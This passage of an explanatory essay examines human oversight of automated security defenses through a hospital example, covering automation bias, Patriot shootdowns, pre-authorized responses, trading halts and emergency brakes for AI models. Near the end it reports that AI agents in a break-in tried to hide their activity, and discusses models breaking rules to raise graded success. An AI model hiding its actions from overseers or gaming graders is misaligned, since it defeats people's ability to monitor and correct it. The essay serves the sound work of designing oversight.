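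Each hour, the hospital could have the reviewer also check 12 actions chosen at random from the 1,188 that the software approved, which would double the workload to 48 minutes. If one of those 1,188 is harmful each hour, the sample would include it about 1% of the time, so the reviewer would take roughly 99 hours on average to find the first one. Random checks can reveal that a filter is badly wrong, but they are a poor way to catch rare mistakes before they do harm.

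### The quality of judgment

People with enough time and few enough cases can still make bad decisions. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, half of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

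Professionals also follow wrong automated advice, not just students in a simulated cockpit, who may not try as hard. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%, so experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

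Those researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of decision aids in medicine and found a milder effect: wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Rare problems are also easier to miss. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched cluttered images for tools, much as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In the earlier hospital planner example, staff rejected two recommendations out of 200, which is also one in 100. Filtering may help because it makes harmful actions a larger share of what the reviewer sees. Five of the 12 actions in the queue are harmful, compared with one in 200 among all 1,200.

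Too many alerts have a similar effect. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed security analysts and found that many of the alarms the analysts dismissed were technically correct but had a harmless cause, such as an administrator doing routine work. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings. Many of those overrides were sensible, which is partly why doctors form the habit. In a later study of American clinics, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that acceptance of reminders dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit.

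### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot system uses radar to track and classify objects, and can either fire by itself or recommend that its crew fire.

On March 23, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked its normal communications equipment, so its operators had little outside information to contradict the display. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

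On April 2, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a false missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

In the first case, a person had the final say but relied on the machine's classification. In the second, people thought they still had the final say, but they had already given it up through a setting.

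The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. The Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the board judged it a success against them. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign. If a system misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was therefore a poor fit for a sky full of friendly planes. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

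It also found that the different air-defense systems shared and combined information poorly. Doing this better might have saved the Tornado, so the case supports combining information across systems as well as being careful about who fires.

### Whether people should approve single actions

Several security companies want to remove people from routine approvals. Sean Malone, head of information security at BeyondTrust, argues in SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* that the fastest intrusions leave no time for handoffs or ticket queues. Unit 42 recommends giving software explicit authority to contain an attack, for example by isolating a machine. Microsoft (2026) tells organizations to prepare for both attackers and defenders to work increasingly at machine speed. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that scale is also a problem,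 because companies may soon run thousands of AI agents.

Malone, Unit 42 and Microsoft all speak for companies that sell security products, but their argument is sound for the fastest quarter of intrusions. It is weaker for the typical intrusion, where defenders have a median of two days to respond, by Unit 42's own figures.

On the other side, the Defense Science Board advised giving operators more control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, concluded that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, so leaving somebody at the console achieves little without much better training. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Assume Autonomy* (Ferguson,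 2026) falls between the two camps, urging security leaders to rethink authority and oversight before machine-speed decisions outpace human control.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the software wants to lock an account and a review would take ten minutes. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *H* the harm an attacker would do in those ten minutes, *W* the harm of locking out an innocent employee, and *c* the share of mistaken locks that the reviewer would catch. If the reviewer never rejects a correct lock, acting at once is better when

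*p* × *H* > *c* × (1 − *p*) × *W*

If the chance of an attack is 50%, *H* is 4 and *W* is 10, waiting for a perfect reviewer is worthwhile because 2 is less than 5. If the reviewer catches only 30% of mistaken locks, the right-hand side falls to 1.5 and waiting is no longer worthwhile. Evidence of automation bias therefore weakens the case for requiring approvals as well as the case for trusting them. Hawley would respond by improving the reviewer, but that works only for as many decisions as a well-trained person can handle.

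If the money can't move until morning, *H* is close to zero, and it is worth waiting ten minutes for even a mediocre reviewer. If the intruder is copying patient records, *H* is large and the software should lock the account immediately, so people have to approve that action beforehand. Cutting the power to a ward has such a large *W* that the hospital should nearly always wait for somebody to check. It should spend its money on making sure that person is awake, informed and not reviewing 29 other things in the same hour.

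## Setting limits and authorizing responses in advance

When the hospital needs an action within seconds, somebody has to approve it before the attack begins. They can spend a month debating it, but they have to decide without having seen the attack.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy

In section 27 of his report, Drexler addresses the worry that competition will force people to hand their decisions to machines. He accepts that this will happen in what he calls tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, because people who insist on making these decisions themselves will lose to competitors who use software that decides faster and better.

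He thinks strategy is different because its quality matters more than how quickly it is chosen. A strategy guides actions over months or years, so spending an extra week improving it usually does no harm. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow fast action, since it can include instructions to act immediately if a certain event occurs. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which still provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice.

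Drexler also argues that machines' better judgment is not a reason to let them choose. A system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options instead, and it doesn't need to score them on one scale. It can use the Pareto criterion, which drops an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose the hospital's planner has four options for the contractor attack (the figures are invented, and lower is better in every column).

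| Option | Hours without cooling | Departments disrupted | Chance the intruder keeps a way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the contractor's connection now | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Close all outside connections now | 1 | 12 | 3% |
| Watch for an hour, then close the contractor's connection | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Watch for an hour, then close all outside connections | 2 | 12 | 5% |

The planner drops the last option because the second is at least as good in every column. The choice among the other three depends on how much disruption the hospital would accept to shut the intruder out, and the planner can leave that choice to the staff.

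Drexler expects that surprises requiring large, unplanned changes of strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, particularly if people have taken good advice beforehand. If one occurs, a decision maker can make "a quick, gut choice" from the menu, or the approved strategy can allow "great flexibility" in extraordinary circumstances. Handing over increasingly high-level decisions would therefore bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, and he predicts that senior people will keep their authority unless somebody forces them out. In section 29, he applies this to security, where software would respond to attacks at its own speed while people chose among strategies more slowly.

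The nuclear example supports only the part of this argument about choosing quickly from prepared plans. A president would pick one, probably with ten minutes or less to think, and then give the order. No software is allowed to carry out the plans, so the example doesn't cover a machine acting on standing approval.

The claim that surprises are rare is also weaker in security than elsewhere. An attacker, unlike a storm, looks for holes in an emergency plan, so the events he is most likely to cause are the ones nobody planned for. The hospital also lacks the huge advantage in resources that Drexler's security services would have.

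### The board and the chief executive

Ngo objected to Shah that a person who merely stands ready to stop an AI resembles a board of directors, and this objection also applies to Drexler's senior decision makers. Ngo argued that advising on a chief executive's job is about as hard as doing it, so an AI good enough to advise would already be doing most of the work. He added that outsiders often can't tell whether a chief executive has moral limits or only behaves well while the public is watching. Shah replied that people do have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with what they would have over a superintelligent agent with a long-term goal.

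A board has a lot of formal authority. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets their pay, and keeps certain decisions for itself, such as whether to sell the company. Many boards also list what the chief executive may sign alone, such as contracts up to $5 million.

Directors can't use this authority if they don't hear about trouble. In 2015, three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination. A shareholder sued, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court held that he had made a plausible case that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

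A board with the legal power to dismiss an executive also needs a workable way to run the company afterward. OpenAI's board lacked one when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. It agreed to take him back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

The hospital would need evidence about the planner's behavior from nurses, suppliers and logs that the planner can't edit, as well as from the planner's own reports. Its staff would also need to practice running the defenses without the planner. If they last practiced two years ago, they would hesitate, with good reason, to switch the planner off.

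Ngo's comparison fits someone who has only a stop button. But the signing schedule restricts a chief executive even when the directors aren't paying attention, provided the bank refuses payments over the limit. Advance approval can work the same way if ordinary software enforces it.

### The parts of a pre-authorized response

A pre-authorized response is an action that people have approved in advance for software to take immediately when stated conditions are met. The hospital might write one like this for the caller's attack.

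| Part | Payment hold |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A supplier's bank details change within 24 hours of a phone reset on the same account |
| Permitted action | Hold payments to the new bank details, and nothing else |
| Limit on scope | At most 20 payments a day and 100 a month, never including wages |
| Expiry | Noon on the next working day |
| Reversal | A clerk calls the supplier on the old number and releases the payment |
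| Later review | Someone outside the security team examines every hold once a month |

The trigger here is a pair of events, but it could also be a probability from the shared picture. If the response prevents harm *H* when there is an attack and does harm *W* when there isn't, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of an attack is above

*W* / (*H* + *W*)

Suppose a theft would lose the hospital $80,000 and a mistaken hold would lead to a $200 late fee. The threshold for holding a payment is then about a 0.25% chance of theft, or 1 in 400, so the hospital can sensibly hold a payment on evidence far too weak to accuse anybody.

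Such a low threshold produces many mistaken holds, which is one reason to limit their number. The limit also lets the hospital calculate the most harm the response could do. If all 100 holds in a month were mistaken, late fees would total $20,000. A monthly limit matters because short-term limits add up. A defense that may lock 20 accounts an hour could lock 14,400 in a 30-day month without exceeding that limit, and a committee that meets monthly would learn of it afterward.

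Expiry is hard to get right because the system needs a default for when nobody has checked by noon. If the payment then goes out automatically, a thief can get the money just by waiting. If it stays on hold, the response hasn't really expired. The best default is the one that would do less harm if it were wrong. The payment should stay on hold while the system calls the finance director, but a doctor's locked account should reopen, perhaps without access to the finance system.

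A reviewer who found no thefts among 60 holds might wrongly conclude that the rule was useless. If each hold had a 1 in 400 chance of stopping a theft, there would be no thefts among 60 holds about 86% of the time. The reviewer should compare the late fees with the losses the rule is meant to prevent, and change the threshold if the estimates behind it were wrong. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes plans that provide for their own revision, with results used to change both the means and the ends. At the hospital, the committee can tighten, loosen or withdraw the permission, but the defense that uses it can't.

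### Actions that people can and can't undo

On November 9, 1979, screens at the US air defense headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live system. Within minutes, fighter planes had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called the planes back. The false alarm used only some fuel because planes, unlike missiles, can be called back after launch.

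The hospital can divide its responses in the same way, but it has to consider whether the consequences can be undone, not just whether the action can. Anyone can switch the cooling back on, but the medicines spoil after four hours and 20 minutes without it. An administrator can unlock an account in seconds, but that doesn't help a patient whose nurse couldn't look up a dose while it was locked.

| Action | May software take it alone? | If nobody responds |
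|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment to new bank details | Yes, except wages and suppliers of urgent items such as oxygen | It stays on hold, and the finance director gets a call |
| Lock an office worker's account | Yes, for an hour | It opens without access to payments |
| Lock a nurse's or doctor's account | No, but software may block its access to finance and building controls | Access to patient records continues |
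| Close a contractor's remote connection | Yes, if the equipment keeps running on its own thermostat | It stays closed, and a technician goes to look |
| Cut power or ventilation to a ward | No, the duty engineer and a senior nurse must agree | Power and ventilation stay on |

"Cutting off a building system" can therefore mean closing its remote connection or cutting its power. Either would shut the intruder out, but closing the connection leaves the cooling running, while cutting the power could stop a ventilator. If wrongly cutting the power were 50 times as harmful as letting the intruder continue until somebody checked, the formula would require a 98% probability of an attack before cutting it. The shared picture of the caller's attack reached 50%, so software shouldn't have permission to cut the power.

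People need a way to bypass even reversible actions. Many hospitals have an emergency procedure called "breaking the glass", which lets a clinician open a blocked record by giving a reason, so a patient in danger doesn't have to wait for the security team. The system logs the access and someone checks it later. A caller with a stolen account could abuse this procedure, but he would leave a record.

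### Missile defense and military command

Aegis, the defense system on many US Navy ships, lets the crew decide how much to automate. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew sets up "doctrine statements" that describe a threat by features such as its speed, height and direction. In manual mode and two partly automated modes, a person must act before the ship fires. In Auto-Special mode, the computer fires at anything that matches the description, but the crew can intervene to stop it, and can block every launch by turning a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch. The software can therefore choose what to shoot and when on its own, but only within a description that people chose for that day and area.

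US policy on autonomous weapons allows responses to be authorized in advance, within limits. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is open to wide interpretation, and the requirement doesn't mean that a person must approve each shot. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets. A weapon should also finish within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions, so its authorization is limited in scope and expires.

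The closest military parallel to the hospital's integrated defenses is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon program to link sensors and weapons across all the armed services. One of its tools, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite, drone and other data, marks possible targets, and helps staff match weapons to them. The military says the software may highlight targets and suggest weapons, but people approve the strikes.

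That leaves formal authority with the same people but changes their work. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco found that about 20 people in an Army unit using Maven could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Each person is then responsible for about 100 times as much, so a commander could gradually become one of Ngo's directors without any change in the rules.

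### Trading halts and the flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the "flash crash" partly to one firm's automated sale of 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set its program to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders passed many of the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

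At 2:45:28 PM, software at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. In the market for individual shares, however, many firms' programs had paused automatically because prices were moving so strangely. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. A market-wide halt was never triggered because it required the Dow Jones index to fall 10%, and the index fell just over 9% at most.

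Regulators have since tightened the rules. Exchange software halts all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next morning. Trading in a large company's shares usually pauses for five minutes if their price stays at a set limit for 15 seconds. Brokers must also cap what their customers' programs can order. Programs may trade freely within those caps, and exchange software may halt them without human approval. People set the thresholds beforehand and decide afterward which trades to cancel.

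Trading halts have side effects. On August 24, 2015, the rule for individual securities triggered 1,278 halts. Many involved funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth while its shares weren't trading.

A market can stop trading because a pause mostly just delays people, but a ship can't pause an incoming missile. The hospital has domains of both kinds. Its payments can wait until tomorrow, so "stop when in doubt" is a good rule for the payments defense. The cooling defense needs a different rule because the attacker wants the cooling to stop.

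### Security products

Commercial security software divides authority similarly. Microsoft Defender combines signals from computers, email, user accounts and cloud services. When the evidence of an attack is strong enough, its automatic attack disruption feature may disable an account or isolate a computer without human approval. Administrators can exclude particular accounts beforehand and undo any action afterward. Microsoft leaves the full investigation and the repairs to the customer's staff. So the software may contain an attack by itself, but it doesn't decide when the attack is over, and that decision could turn a bounded incident into an open-ended one.

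Vendors also have permission to update their products, which customers seldom think about. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair large numbers of them by hand.

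CrowdStrike had a good reason to send the update quickly, because updates of this kind give the software information about new attacks. But nothing limited how many machines an update could reach at once. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of them first, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers, and somebody would probably have noticed in time to stop the rest. The failure also shows why the hospital should test its reversals under bad conditions, since a release button on the finance server is useless if the response has disconnected that server.

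### How advance approval fails

Attackers who know what triggers a response can set it off deliberately to cause harm. Suppose the hospital locks any account after five wrong passwords. Someone who wants to keep 30 doctors out of their records needs only their names and 150 wrong guesses. The rule would work exactly as written, but for a purpose no one foresaw. Before approving a response, the committee should ask whether an attacker might want it to happen. Locking doctors out fails this test badly, while a payment hold does fairly well because a thief gains nothing from it.

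Broader permissions can cover unforeseen situations, as when Drexler allows great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. But someone has to judge which circumstances are extraordinary, and if that is the planner, the permission has no limit. Governments have the same problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined were responsible and anyone who had harbored them. The key passage is 60 words long and has no expiry date. By 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, presidents had cited it for action in 14 countries. Some of those operations may have been justified, but the authorization gave little basis for deciding which ones.

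One way a hospital can test a permission is to look for a useful action that it forbids. The payment hold forbids locking the account, even if that would help. Permission to "contain the intruder by any necessary means" forbids nothing that a planner might want to do, and nobody can calculate its worst case. A hospital can gain some flexibility by approving more actions, each with its own limit, and letting the planner combine them. The response to the contractor attack requires a closed connection, a held invoice and a technician, and the hospital could have approved all three separately without foreseeing the attack. Any action not approved in advance would still have to wait for a person to approve it.

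Automated systems can also trigger each other, even when each works as designed. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses missiles' radar. An automatic gun on a nearby American frigate, the USS Jarrett, targeted the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt.

At the hospital, a chain of automated responses could start when the payments defense holds an invoice. The contractor's billing software suspends service for nonpayment, which closes the maintenance connection. The building defense reports the lost connection as suspicious, the estimated probability of an attack in the shared picture rises, and the payments defense holds more invoices. If each response provokes *r* further responses on average, and *r* is below 1, the average total is 1 / (1 − *r*), including the first. That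 is two responses when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the responses can continue until something outside the chain stops them.

Two fairly simple measures can reduce *r*. The defenses can label their own actions in the shared picture, so that the fusion system doesn't count the effects as new evidence of an attack. The hospital can also set one limit on the total number of automatic responses across all four domains. Separate limits wouldn't be enough, because each defense could stay within its own while the sequence continued. Neither measure covers the contractor's software, which the hospital doesn't own, so someone may still have to make a phone call to stop the loop.

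### Stopping a system in the middle of a task

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants every company to have an "emergency brake" that lets an authorized person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. He argued for this in a long post in October 2026, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Companies can't trace a model's behavior to its training data or internal settings the way engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code. Nadella would therefore treat every advanced model as an insider risk, like an employee with wide access who could make a mistake or come under an attacker's control.

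The controls would be outside the model. "We need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it," he wrote. His other principles would give the hospital's committee much of what a board needs. Every meaningful action should leave evidence that people can read but nobody can alter, and audits shouldn't depend on the model under review. No important outcome should depend on a single model, which would also make any one model easier to switch off.

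Microsoft also wants to train its models to accept being stopped. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the company's aim as AI that is "problem-oriented" and tends toward the domain specific, within limits and without a high degree of autonomy. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the company published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026, which is expected to guide model development from 2027. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. Microsoft plans to use the code in training after a six-week public comment period.

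The draft also tells models to consider any violation of the code a failure. This limits the means a model can use to pursue an open-ended goal, because reaching the target by breaking a rule doesn't count as success. How well this works in training depends on how often graders detect violations. Suppose an honest plan succeeds 90% of the time and a rule-breaking plan 95%. If graders score detected violations as failures, the honest plan scores higher on average when they detect more than about 5% of violations. If the honest plan succeeds only half the time and the rule-breaking plan still succeeds 95% of the time, they have to detect more than about 47%. The rule is therefore weakest on hard tasks, where breaking it raises a model's success rate the most.

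Nadella's brake doesn't depend on that training having worked, but it must reach every copy of the model. BNN Bloomberg reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and at times tried to hide their activity. Sending each agent a stop message would be unreliable because it depends on the agent complying. If all the agents need permissions from one outside system, an operator can cancel those permissions together, and every later command fails. An agent that has obtained its own passwords could continue, which is another reason to grant permissions one step at a time.

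Stopping a system can also do damage. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which began sending millions of unwanted orders. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and those began sending unwanted orders too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm had no adequate procedures to guide employees through such an incident.

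The EU's AI Act requires that people supervising a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state". Stopping a plan partway through can leave an unsafe one. Suppose the planner is moving the pharmacy's medicines from a faulty cooling unit to a spare, and someone stops it after it has turned off the faulty unit but before it has turned on the spare. The medicines will spoil even though the stop worked. The planner should start the spare unit first, and every plan should state what the executor must finish or undo if it is stopped between two steps.

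The hospital also has to decide what keeps running when it stops the planner. Shutting down all four defenses to stop one misbehaving planner would leave the hospital undefended, giving an attacker a strong reason to provoke a shutdown or steal the account of someone who can order one. A safer stop would cancel the planner's permissions and leave each defense following its own fixed rules. In the earlier payments example, that would lower the average result from 8 to 6. Because stopping the planner loses so little, the hospital can let any one of several people on duty do it, and require two of them to turn the planner back on.
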